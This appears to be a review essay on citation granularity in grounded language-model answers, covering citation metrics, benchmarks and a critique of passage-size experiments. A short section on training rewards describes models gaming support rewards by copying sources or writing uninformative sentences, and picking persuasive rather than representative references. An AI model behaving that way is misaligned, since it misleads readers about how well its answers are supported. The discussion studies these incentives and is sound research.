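# Human verifiability and model performance in grounded language-model answers

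## How language models cite sources and who the citations serve

A grounded answer is one in which a language model ties its statements to passages in identified sources, using numbered markers, links or short quotations. Search tools such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were producing such answers by early 2023. Language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. Citations let readers check a claim by opening the cited passage, when they would otherwise have to trust the claim or research it themselves.

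Many designers prefer short, exact citations, down to a single sentence, because they expect a person to check them. But the model has to work with the same passages, which may not suit it as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* that sentence-level citation lowers the quality of models' citations. Their result raises the questions of whether a format designed for human checkers harms the model's performance and whether it helps those checkers as intended.

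### From documents to a cited answer

A language model can receive evidence before, during or after writing its answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on how language models cite sources. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Another 20% use documents supplied by the user, 18% look for evidence after the model has drafted its answer, and 4% let the model decide to search while it is writing.

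The software then cuts the documents into passages and numbers them. A passage may be a whole web page, a block of a hundred words or one sentence. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) put a numbered tag before every sentence of a document and gave the model one worked example. They told the model to end each factual statement with the numbers of the sentences it had used, for instance 6 to 8, and to leave the citation empty after introductions and summaries. Commercial systems work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its system splits each document into chunks, and a chunk is the smallest unit that Claude can cite. If the chunks are sentences, Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones.

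A model can also quote its source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that writes a claim, then a document title, then a supporting quotation. During the quotation, the software lets the model produce only strings that occur in the source, so the wording is always exact.

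In all these formats, the citation is also text the model generates, and nothing forces it to match the computation that produced the statement. Menick and colleagues say explicitly that their training rewards agreement between answer and evidence but does not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects the model's reason for the claim. A citation helps a reader check a statement but is poor evidence of how the model arrived at it.

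Readers want cited passages that are short but contain enough evidence to judge the statement. Verifiability here means how quickly and reliably a person can tell whether the cited evidence supports a statement, and time to verify is how long that decision takes. The model, by contrast, must find facts in several places, combine them into a sentence, and cite them using only the passage numbers it is given. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model receives the entire document whatever the passage size, so changing the size changes the units it can cite but not the information available to it.

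### Measuring citations

Citation granularity, *k*, is the number of sentences in the smallest passage a model can cite. Citation volume, *V*, is the total number of source sentences cited for one statement, which equals *k* times the number of cited passages. Citing two passages gives a volume of 16 when *k* is 8 and a volume of 2 when *k* is 1.

Three more measures describe how good the citations are. Citation precision (*P*) is the share of cited passages that bear on the statement. Citation recall (*R*) is how fully all the cited passages, taken together, support it. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

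F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a model writes that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites three separate sentences. One reports that cycling strengthens the heart, another that regular cyclists have healthier arteries, and the third gives annual bicycle sales. Here *k* is 1 and *V* is 3. Two of the three sentences are relevant, so precision is 2/3, or about 0.67. Together they support the claim about cardiovascular health but not the one about cholesterol, so the support is partial and recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.5 / 1.17, or about 0.57.

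If the three sentences had been adjacent and the model had cited them as one passage, with *k* equal to 3, the reader would have the same text to check, and volume would still be 3 and recall 0.5. But precision would rise to 1, because the single cited passage contains something relevant, and F1 would rise to 0.67.

The example follows the scoring rules of LongBench-Cite, the benchmark of 1,000 English and Chinese queries that Zhang and colleagues introduced. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gives each statement a recall score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and each citation a precision score of 0 or 1. The benchmark averages these scores over the response and computes F1 from the averages. A statement with no citation gets a recall of 1 if it only introduces, links or sums up other statements, and 0 if it needed a source. The benchmark also measures citation length, the average number of tokens (word fragments)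 in a cited snippet, to guard against citing the whole document for everything. When people scored 150 of the responses by the same rules, GPT-4o matched them on 75.0% of recall judgments and 88.8% of precision judgments. GPT-4o tended to be stricter because cited snippets often contained phrases such as "he" or "our method" whose meaning depended on text outside the snippet.

Other benchmarks would score the cycling statement at zero. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, presented a benchmark called ALCE in which recall is all or nothing, and a citation can count toward precision only if its statement has full recall. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used human judges and a similar rule, under which a partly supporting citation counts only when the citations jointly support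 the whole statement. If the sentence on arteries were replaced with one on cholesterol, all three schemes would give a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. Because they treat partial support differently, an F1 from one benchmark is not comparable with an F1 from another.

The names for similar measures also vary. Citation coverage, the share of an answer's sentences whose citations support every claim in them, is close to what Liu and colleagues call citation recall. They also use "verifiability", a word they took from Wikipedia's content policy, to mean that a text's citations are complete and accurate. This property of the text does not determine how long a person needs to confirm its claims.

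### Three meanings of performance

Short citations could hurt a model's performance in any of three senses: attribution quality, answer correctness or correctness ratio. Attribution quality is how well citations support the statements they accompany, whether or not those statements are true. Precision, recall, F1 and coverage all measure it. Answer correctness is whether the answer agrees with a reference answer, whatever it cites. LongBench-Cite scores correctness by removing the citation markers and having GPT-4o grade the remaining text. It also reports the correctness ratio, which divides that grade by the model's grade when it isn't asked to cite.

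Usefulness to the reader is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that a response was helpful and informative. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the same quality but judged such ratings difficult to automate, so they used correctness as a proxy. This is practical, but an answer can match its reference and still be tedious to read or miss what the person wanted to know.

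A model can answer correctly but cite text that does not fully support its answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly answered a question involving a man named Alberic III but cited only the sentence that introduced him. It left out the neighbouring sentences needed to establish the relationship that the answer asserted.

GopherCite's answers could be supported by their quotations and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page reporting the company's slogan. Raters marked this false answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found that raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This was partly because the format required a supporting quotation, and hardly anyone publishes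 a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

### How short citations became the standard

Early systems needed citations as much for paid raters as for the public. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser. The model could quote extracts from the pages it opened, and the software stored each extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored extracts. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The extracts made the comparisons manageable. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether a claim is true can take expertise and independent research, while judging whether a set of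 sources supports it is much easier and follows a procedure that can be written down, so raters agree more.

GopherCite followed a few months later and addressed the same concern. Raters saw each claim beside its quotation and judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The reward model was also given only the quotation, so that it would judge from the same evidence as the raters. Menick and colleagues contrasted this with LaMDA, a Google dialogue system that showed only a web address and left users to find the evidence on the page. They wrote that specific quotations allow faster appraisal than links to entire pages.

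*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means for a source to support a statement, under the name "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* passes the test if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the cited part of the source. The paper's example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth in one sentence and the album's release date, November 1968, in the next, so the listener has to work out his age from the two dates. The second sentence also begins with "His", which is unclear without the first. The test does not require the source to be correct. It also allows *P* to be a whole paragraph or a single sentence, and the preference for shorter passages came from elsewhere.

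Benchmarks then began to automate the evaluation of citations. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) kept human annotation as the gold standard but showed that an automatic measure tracked it well enough for development work. ALCE went further and scored citations with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Gao and colleagues gave two reasons for using 100-word passages in ALCE: people can verify a short passage more easily than a web page, and more short passages fit into the limited text a model could then read at once. The second reason is weaker now that models accept far longer inputs.

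LongBench-Cite has models cite sentences instead of fixed blocks of 128 tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that such blocks cut sentences in half, and that whole sentences are finer-grained and more user-friendly. Models could still cite several consecutive sentences at once, and GPT-4o often did, with an average snippet of 220 tokens, or about six sentences. The benchmark treats a shorter average snippet as a sign that users can validate the answer more easily. This assumes that snippet length reflects a reader's effort, which the token count itself cannot test.

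*Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (Cao and Wang, 2024) introduced SCiFi, a dataset of 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs whose citations show which part of a sentence each source supports, so that readers need not work this out themselves. The cited source is still a whole document, and *k* does not change. As evidence that readers value such precision, Cao and Wang found mid-sentence citations in 85% of 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, and more often in the most viewed ones. This is weak evidence about what helps a reader, because popular articles probably also attract more editors.

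Recent benchmarks are moving toward sentence-level citation, but most studies use citations to whole documents or paragraphs. The survey by Schreieder and colleagues found document-level citation in 43% of studies, paragraph-level in 40%, sentence-level in 12% and token-level in 2%, although use of the finer units is growing faster.

*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cites fragments of source sentences rather than whole sentences. It argues that a full sentence can include irrelevant material that adds to the reading time, and can also lack something the reader needs. In the paper's example, the cited sentence contains the answer to a question about a reef but doesn't make clear which reef it describes.

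## Why easy checking and good synthesis might conflict, and why they might not

In the reef example, the cited sentence is short but hard to check because it does not name the reef. Citing the whole paragraph would fix this but give the reader more to read. Adding only the clause that names the reef would fix it while adding very little to read. Designing answers for human checkers conflicts with other aims only where no such small fix exists.

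### Trade-offs and poor designs

Suppose a team compares four citation formats on two measures, with these invented figures:

| Format | Statements fully supported | Time to verify a statement |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60% | 30 seconds |
| One sentence plus the clause naming its subject | 75% | 20 seconds |
| One paragraph | 85% | 35 seconds |
| Whole page | 85% | 120 seconds |

The team can discard the one-sentence format, because adding the naming clause improves both measures. It can also discard the whole page, which supports no more statements than the paragraph and takes far longer to check. It then has to choose between the paragraph, which supports more statements, and the sentence with its naming clause, which is quicker to check. These two designs form the trade-off frontier, the set of designs for which no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on the other.

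A study that compared only the one-sentence and paragraph formats would exaggerate the drawbacks of short citations, because it would leave out a better short format. Researchers have to measure both aims and include the best designs they know of to establish a trade-off. Wang and colleagues measured citation quality but not readers' effort, and they call the trade-off between the two an open question.

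### Sentences that depend on their neighbours

One reason easy checking and good synthesis might conflict is that writers name a subject once and then use "he", "the company" or "the final", so a sentence taken from the middle of a paragraph may not make sense alone. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) gave the name "decontextualization" to rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning without the surrounding text. Their example is a football sentence that begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". To stand alone, it needs the names of the team, Croatia, and the competition, the FIFA World Cup.

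Only about 30% of the Wikipedia sentences that Choi and colleagues sampled were clear on their own. Roughly 60% became clear after small edits, and about 10% depended too heavily on the preceding text to be fixed that way. The sample left out the first sentence of each page, which usually names the subject, so 30% is probably a little low for Wikipedia as a whole. In a pilot study, though, news and literary writing were harder to fix than Wikipedia.

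This problem occurred in the Alberic III example from Wang and colleagues. The evidence spanned sentences 6 to 8, but the model cited only sentence 6, which names Alberic. Merging the three sentences into one passage let a single citation cover everything the reader needed.

The real Alberic was an eleventh-century count of Tusculum, and a typical biography of him has the same structure. One sentence gives his name and title, and a later one states that "he" married Ermelina and that his son became Pope Benedict IX. If an answer includes the claim that Alberic was the pope's father, it needs both sentences as support, because the first doesn't mention the pope and the second doesn't name Alberic.

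But the model in Wang and colleagues' example could have cited sentences 6 to 8 as a range, giving the reader the same text as the merged passage. So the argument also assumes that models leave out necessary neighbouring sentences even when they are free to cite them. If they do, single-sentence citations should miss needed context more often than paragraph citations for the same amount of cited text. Rewriting every source sentence to stand alone before the model cites it should shrink that gap. Wang and colleagues' finding that sentence-level citation lowers citation quality fits the first prediction but does not test the second.

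Some of the apparent damage may come from the scoring. GPT-4o marked down snippets in LongBench-Cite for an unexplained "he", but a reader who sees the sentence highlighted in the source can check the line above to find out who "he" is. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, interpret every quotation in its original context, so under their rules a missing name need not count against a citation.

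When a citation doesn't name its subject, the annotation rules in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* call for adding only the nearest earlier clause that does, so the remedy doesn't have to be a longer passage. Of the paper's 800 hand-labelled examples, 400 needed several separate fragments, either to supply a missing name or to join facts from different places. The researchers chose their material to include these examples, so the proportion doesn't show how common such cases are.

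### Claims that stand alone

People and software often check a long answer by splitting it into "atomic" claims, each stating one fact, and comparing each claim with the evidence. A claim taken out of context can lose its meaning, just as a source sentence can.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If "she" in the claim is replaced only with "Ann Jansson", a checker could match the claim to a page about another Ann Jansson and wrongly mark it as supported. The claim has to specify "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". But if it also gives her date of birth and club, a page has to confirm those details too, which few pages will do.

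Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a molecular fact, and they define it by two criteria:

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim has the same truth conditions as it had in the answer.
- **Minimality:** among all the wordings that meet the first criterion, it is the one that the largest number of documents fully support.

The method first prompts GPT-4 to check whether several people or things share the subject's name and, if so, to identify what would tell them apart, such as profession or birth year. It then prompts GPT-4 to rewrite the claim with that detail added.

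Adding too much context to a claim makes errors harder to locate. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. If the evidence confirms the date but does not mention that the album is a compilation, the whole claim fails, even though the original fact was correct. They estimated that two existing rewriting methods caused this kind of problem in 1.7% and 9.6% of claims.

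They also tested 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A check counted as correct only if it matched the human verdict and relied on a document about the right person.

| Wording of the claims | Average length | Correct checks |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, no context added | 7.6 words | 68.7% |
| SAFE, an existing method that edits sparingly | 9.9 words | 73.4% |
| Molecular | 15.0 words | 74.7% |
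| Simple prompt to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% |

Among the three rewriting methods, the more accurate ones produced longer claims. But length is a crude measure of unnecessary context. When the researchers inspected 25 claims by hand, they judged 52% of the molecular versions both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. The sample is small, but it suggests that the molecular method looks better when the measure is closer to what a checker needs.

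Adding context to make a claim more precise can require longer citations or additional ones. Once a claim specifies the Swedish footballer, a cited sentence that reads "she won a medal" no longer supports it, and the citation has to include the text that identifies her.

### Answers that combine sources

People often ask a model a question because no single page answers it. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. One source describes Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, as the largest moon in the solar system, and another gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,268 km. The model's answer, that Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km across, appears in neither source. A reader has to check both passages and notice that the largest moon in the solar system must also be Jupiter's largest.

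Worledge and colleagues arrange answers by how far they move from their sources. If *u* is a sentence in the answer and *Q* is the set of quotations cited for it, the main types are:

- **Quoted:** *u* repeats *Q* word for word, with a few linking words.
- **Paraphrased:** *u* and *Q* convey the same information, so each implies the other (*Q* ⇔ *u*).
- **Entailed:** *Q* implies *u* (*Q* ⇒ *u*), but *u* may drop details or skip steps of reasoning.
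- **Abstractive:** *u* may also contain claims that no citation covers.

A reader checking a quoted sentence only has to make sure that the quotation isn't out of context. For a paraphrase, the reader has to compare meanings, and for an entailed sentence, the reader has to redo the inference. If usefulness comes from the inference, the most useful sentences will also be the slowest to check. Passage size has little effect on this, because the reader has to combine the facts about Ganymede whether the citations are sentences or paragraphs.

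A writer can make a synthesized answer easier to check by showing the steps, with one cited sentence for Ganymede's rank among moons, another for its diameter and a third for the conclusion. This makes the answer longer, and some readers will find it tedious. Easy checking and good synthesis conflict only if people find answers more useful but take longer to verify them as the answers move from quotation to synthesis. Showing the steps must also either fail to save that time or make the answers less useful.

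### Rewards for looking well supported

Training could create a conflict between easy checking and good synthesis even where language does not. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly. They suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

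Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express a similar incentive as an equation. Suppose the reward *R* is the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. Let ρ be the share of sentences copied from the passages, *s<sub>c</sub>* the proportion of copied sentences that have support, and *s<sub>a</sub>* the proportion for sentences the model writes itself. Then:

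R = ρ*s<sub>c</sub>* + (1 − ρ)*s<sub>a</sub>* = *s<sub>a</sub>* + ρ(*s<sub>c</sub>* − *s<sub>a</sub>*)

Copied sentences almost always have support, so *s<sub>c</sub>* is larger than *s<sub>a</sub>* and the reward rises as the model copies more. If *s<sub>c</sub>* is 0.95 and *s<sub>a</sub>* is 0.80, increasing the copied share from 20% to 60% raises the reward from 0.83 to 0.89, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Pham and colleagues identify two other shortcuts, which are writing less and writing sentences too uninformative to be wrong, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

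Citation rewards can leave the same gap. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, splits a response into claims and has a judge model score each one for recall and precision much as LongBench-Cite does. The citation reward combines these scores with the share of citations that point to a real snippet. None of these terms measures whether the claim matters to the person who asked, so another part of the training must.

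To confirm this argument, researchers would need to show that support scores rise in training while answers lose important content, and that a badly specified reward is not the cause. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding accuracy and detail led a model to add true but barely relevant statements, and that a reward for relevance countered this. If adding a similar reward restores the missing content without making answers harder to check, the original reward was badly designed and there was no true trade-off. The same test applies to the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when training makes its answers easier to check.

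### Citing as a separate step

In post-hoc citation, a model drafts the answer first and a later step looks for supporting passages. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues) splits the finished answer into units of information and traces these back to the document. *VeriCite* (2025) instead uses one prompt to produce a cited draft, others to judge whether each passage is helpful and extract evidence from it, and a final prompt to merge the statements and their citations.

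If writing and citing are separate steps, a designer can choose the passage size for the reader without changing how the model composes the answer. Wang and colleagues used models that wrote and cited in one pass, so a change in passage size could alter both the answer and its citations. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether short passages disrupt the reasoning or only the choice of citations.

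An experiment could show where the difficulty comes from by keeping a set of answers fixed and varying only whether the citing step chooses from sentences or paragraphs. If sentence citations then support the answers as well as paragraph citations do, the difficulty came from writing and citing at the same time. If they still do worse, the difficulty lies in selecting the evidence, and separating the two steps won't be enough to remove it. A model that drafts freely before citing may also write statements that no passage supports, and separating the steps doesn't make it easier for the reader to check a sentence that combines several sources.

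### Finding evidence as a help to the model

Citing sources might even improve answers. A language model chooses each word based on the text before it, so having to locate or quote the relevant passage before making a claim may steer the claim toward the evidence. A citation placed after the claim can't improve that claim, but training that rewards good citations could still teach the model to use its sources more carefully.

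*MCite-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer from retrieved images and text, reports that citation rewards improved answers as well as citations. It suggests that having to cite narrows the range of answers the model considers. Citation precision also rose slightly during training without any reward for it, which hints that learning to answer and learning to cite overlap.

Supporting this argument would require showing that the same model, given the same documents, answers more questions correctly when it searches for evidence first. The comparison would also need a control in which the model writes an equal amount of other text before answering, because writing extra text can help by itself. If the benefit comes from attention to the evidence, it should disappear when the model has to quote irrelevant passages.

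### Where the aims coincide

Readers and models both do badly when a citation doesn't support its claim. Wang and colleagues argue that quick checking is a secondary benefit, because it depends on the cited text being enough to check the claim. A reader sent to the sentence that only names Alberic III has to search the rest of the page, and may take longer than one sent straight to the right paragraph.

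A citation that doesn't support its claim can still make an answer more persuasive. Nakano and colleagues noted that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and could lead to over-reliance, where people accept wrong answers. A system judged on whether users trust it could therefore benefit from citations that don't help a careful reader.

The two aims also diverge once a passage contains all the evidence, because any further text only gives the reader more to search. While labelling 200 statements by hand, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With passages of 16 sentences or more, finding the relevant part became the main task. This was their impression, as they didn't time the work. Timing people as they check statements would show how far the aims coincide. As passages grow, people should become faster and more accurate until the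 evidence is complete, and slower after that.

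## Experiments that change the size of the cited passage

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how passage size affects a model's citations. They gave four models the same long documents and changed only where the numbered passages began and ended. By their measure of citation quality, the models did worst with the shortest passages and usually best with passages of four or eight sentences, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. Part of the difference in citation quality comes from how the measure counts long passages, and part may come from comparing different kinds of statements.

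### One document, six passage sizes

The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI. All four have downloadable weights, and the number in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions. They answered the 585 English queries in LongBench-Cite, which come from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article), GovReport (requests to summarize government reports), MultiFieldQA (factual questions about professional documents), and LongBench-Chat (real users' queries). The documents average between 4,000 and 35,000 words, depending on the dataset.

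For each query, the researchers cut the document into passages of *k* consecutive sentences, where *k* was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. They used the same instructions throughout, asking the model to cite only passages that support each claim. The model could list single passages or ranges, such as 0 to 2. The runs produced 60,976 statements in all.

A single citation covers more text when *k* is larger, which makes it more likely to include support for the statement. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped statements by the number of sentences they cited and compared passage sizes only within each group (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 sentences). They excluded statements that cited a single sentence, which only *k* = 1 can produce, and those that cited 64 or more.

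Some passage sizes are missing from some bands. A single eight-sentence passage already has a volume of 8, so *k* = 8 can't appear in the 4–7 band. Models rarely cite dozens of separate sentences for one statement, so the highest bands lack the shortest passages. The baseline is single sentences in the 4–7 and 8–15 bands, two-sentence passages in the 16–31 band and four-sentence passages in the 32–63 band.

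### Gains from longer passages

The table shows how much citation F1 rose between the baseline and the best passage size for each model, with the best *k* in brackets.

| Sentences cited | Baseline | Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | *k* = 1 | 22% (4) | 29% (4) | 35% (4) | 48% (4) |
| 8–15 | *k* = 1 | 67% (4) | 52% (8) | 80% (8) | 52% (8) |
| 16–31 | *k* = 2 | 2% (8) | 34% (16) | 70% (4) | 97% (8) |
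| 32–63 | *k* = 4 | 42% (16) | 39% (8) | 39% (32) | 5% (16) |

Longer passages beat the baseline in all 16 combinations of model and band. The gains range from 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. The best *k* was 4 or 8 in 12 of the 16 combinations. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 16% to 276%, but 276% matches the gain for one model on one dataset, Llama-70B on LongBench-Chat. Only the first two rows have a true sentence-level baseline, and their gains range from 22% to 80%, with a median of 50%.

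In the 8–15 band, for example, Llama-70B had an average F1 of 0.37 when citing single sentences and 0.67 when citing eight-sentence passages. The single-sentence citations covered slightly more text, an average of 9.8 sentences compared with 8.0, so citing less text does not explain the lower score.

The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence intervals for those two scores are 0.18 to 0.55 and 0.47 to 0.88, and they overlap in every band the paper reports for Llama-70B. The intervals come from resampling the four datasets, which differ a lot from one another. All four models show gains in the same direction, so the general pattern is more certain than the size of any one gain.

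### Little change in correctness

Wang and colleagues also pooled the bands and compared answer correctness at *k* = 1 and at the *k* that gave each model its best citations. Correctness fell by 2.3% for Llama-8B and rose by 0.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.8% for Llama-70B and 4.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Citation F1 rose by between 18% and 59%. The largest change in correctness was from 0.590 to 0.616, and with 585 queries each score has a sampling error of about 0.02. Passage size therefore had no clear effect on whether the answers were right.

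The results within bands are less consistent. In the 16–31 band, Llama-8B's correctness fell 22%, from 0.82 at *k* = 2 to 0.63 at *k* = 8, where its citations were best. The two GPT-OSS models lost 14% and 16% in the same band, while Llama-70B gained in every band, by up to 9%. These losses and gains don't deserve much weight, because correctness applies to a whole answer while the bands group individual statements, so one answer can count in several bands. The researchers therefore rely on the pooled figures.

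If short citations do any harm in this experiment, they reduce attribution quality without affecting answer correctness. A designer could then choose the passage size to improve the citations without worrying much about making the answers worse.

### Differences between tasks and models

The best passage size depended on the task. When Llama-70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 0.32 at *k* = 2 to 0.60 at *k* = 4, then fell to 0.46 at *k* = 16. On GovReport it kept rising, from 0.65 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the evidence lies. A summary sentence usually condenses one long stretch of a report, which a long passage keeps together. A HotpotQA answer combines facts from distant places, so long passages around each fact bring in text the answer doesn't need.

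In one HotpotQA comparison, where Llama-70B cited four to seven sentences, F1 was slightly higher with single sentences (0.524) than with passages of four (0.516), and was 0.380 with pairs.

The gains in the table use the best *k* for each model and band, which a designer could not know in advance. To test a more realistic choice, the researchers split the queries in half, found the best *k* for each dataset on one half and applied it to the other. Over five random splits, F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, and 23% higher on average. This was about 73% of the gain from choosing the best *k* on the second half itself. The method requires the system to recognize the type of task, since a summary and a multi-step question need different values of *k*.

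The effect of model size is less certain. Gains rose steadily with size in the 4–7 and 16–31 bands but not in the other two, and GPT-OSS-120B gained least of all in the 32–63 band. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at combining information across sentences, so they lose more when they have to cite sentences separately. Because the gains are uneven, the ranking of the models also changes with *k*.

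The sharpest contrast in gains, between 2% for Llama-8B and 97% for GPT-OSS-120B, depends heavily on one small dataset, LongBench-Chat. It supplies only 35 of the 585 queries but makes up a quarter of the average because each dataset has equal weight. Llama-8B's F1 on it was 0.545 at *k* = 2 and 0.282 at *k* = 8, the reverse of the usual pattern. Averaging only the other three datasets gives best gains of 25% for Llama-8B, 52% for Llama-70B and 68% for GPT-OSS-120B. The larger models still gain more, but passage size also affects Llama-8B's performance.

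### Why precision rises and recall falls

Precision and recall changed differently as the passages grew. Precision rose steadily with *k* in 15 of the 16 combinations. For GPT-OSS-120B in the 16–31 band, it rose from 0.31 at *k* = 2 to 0.85 at *k* = 16. Wang and colleagues call this boundary tolerance. They argue that models often find the right part of the document but miss the exact sentences, and that a longer passage includes those sentences.

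As the cited passages grew, recall usually peaked and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to signal dilution, in which the additional irrelevant text in long passages causes the model to miss evidence it would otherwise have found. They say F1 is highest where the rise in precision balances the fall in recall.

Dilution is a doubtful explanation here, because the model reads the same irrelevant text at every setting. A simpler explanation is that longer passages cover fewer parts of the document when the total number of cited sentences stays the same. A model that cites 16 sentences as four passages can draw on four parts of the document, but one 16-sentence passage covers only one. If a claim combines two facts from distant pages, no single passage can fully support it. This would lower recall even if irrelevant text did not distract the model, and it fits the results for HotpotQA.

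### How the scoring favours long passages

A more serious problem with the rise in precision is that a passage counts as fully relevant if any part of it bears on the statement, as in the cycling example.

Suppose three sentences in a document are together enough to support a claim. One model cites those three and six irrelevant ones, each as a separate passage. Another cites one eight-sentence passage that contains the same three. The table adds an intermediate case, and its last column gives the F1 score if precision were the share of cited *sentences* that are relevant.

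| What the model cites | Relevant sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 counted by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine single sentences | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two four-sentence passages, one holding all three | 3 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One eight-sentence passage | 3 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Each row has the same evidence and almost the same amount of text, but F1 doubles from the first row to the last. Counting by sentence removes nearly all of the difference.

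The measured results were close to the first row. With single-sentence passages in the 8–15 band, the models cited about nine sentences per statement, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of them relevant. Gains in that band were 52% to 80%, less than the 100% that the counting rule alone produces in the example.

Longer passages would score better even if models chose them carelessly. If a third of the sentences in some part of a document were relevant and scattered at random, the chance that a passage of *k* sentences contained at least one would be 1 − (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 33% for one sentence, 80% for four and 96% for eight. Relevant sentences tend to cluster, so the real increase would be slower, but precision would still rise with *k* even if the model's choices were no better.

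Zhang and colleagues had already noticed the problem. On GovReport, GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, cited snippets about twice as long as those cited by a model they had trained for the task, and they wrote that such long snippets gave commercial models "unfair advantages" in both precision and recall. They treat a range, such as sentences 6 to 8, as one citation with one precision score, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition counts the same range as three citations when *k* is 1. Eight consecutive sentences cited as a range would score as well as the eight-sentence passage under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but much worse under Wang and colleagues'. How much the change in definition lowered the single-sentence scores depends on how often the cited sentences were next to each other.

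Part of the single passage's advantage may be justified. A reader can check it by going to one place in the document, but may have to go to nine places to check nine scattered sentences. If finding each place takes longer than reading the text there, the single passage is easier to use even though it contains as much irrelevant text. The F1 score can't show whether this is the case because it doesn't measure how many places a reader has to visit or how long the reading takes.

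### How much of the gain is real

In 9 of the 16 combinations, the best setting was the longest passage that fits in the band, such as eight sentences in the 8–15 band. A statement at that setting always cites exactly one passage, so its precision can only be 0 or 1 and the counting rule helps it most. These nine combinations also don't show a peak in F1, because they include no passages longer than the best one.

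Wang and colleagues reply that recall avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on where the passage boundaries fall. Recall peaked below the longest passage size in 15 of the 16 combinations, and in 14 it fell between the second-longest size and the longest. A lenient precision score can't make recall fall, so these results show that passages can be too long. Showing that single sentences are too short would require recall to improve as passages grow from the shortest size.

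An appendix to the paper lists the passage size at which recall peaked in each combination:

- In seven, recall was highest at the shortest size, so the gain in F1 came from precision.
- In four, recall and F1 were both highest at the same longer size, so better recall contributed to the gain.
- In five, recall peaked somewhere between the shortest size and the size with the best F1, so it may have ended higher or lower than it started.

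Better recall therefore clearly contributed in only a quarter of the combinations.

The researchers also reply that a model citing single sentences could maximize precision by choosing only the most relevant one, yet the models cited additional sentences. They infer from this that models naturally work with more than a sentence at a time. But the analysis leaves out every statement with a single cited sentence, so the remaining statements at *k* = 1 necessarily cite more than one.

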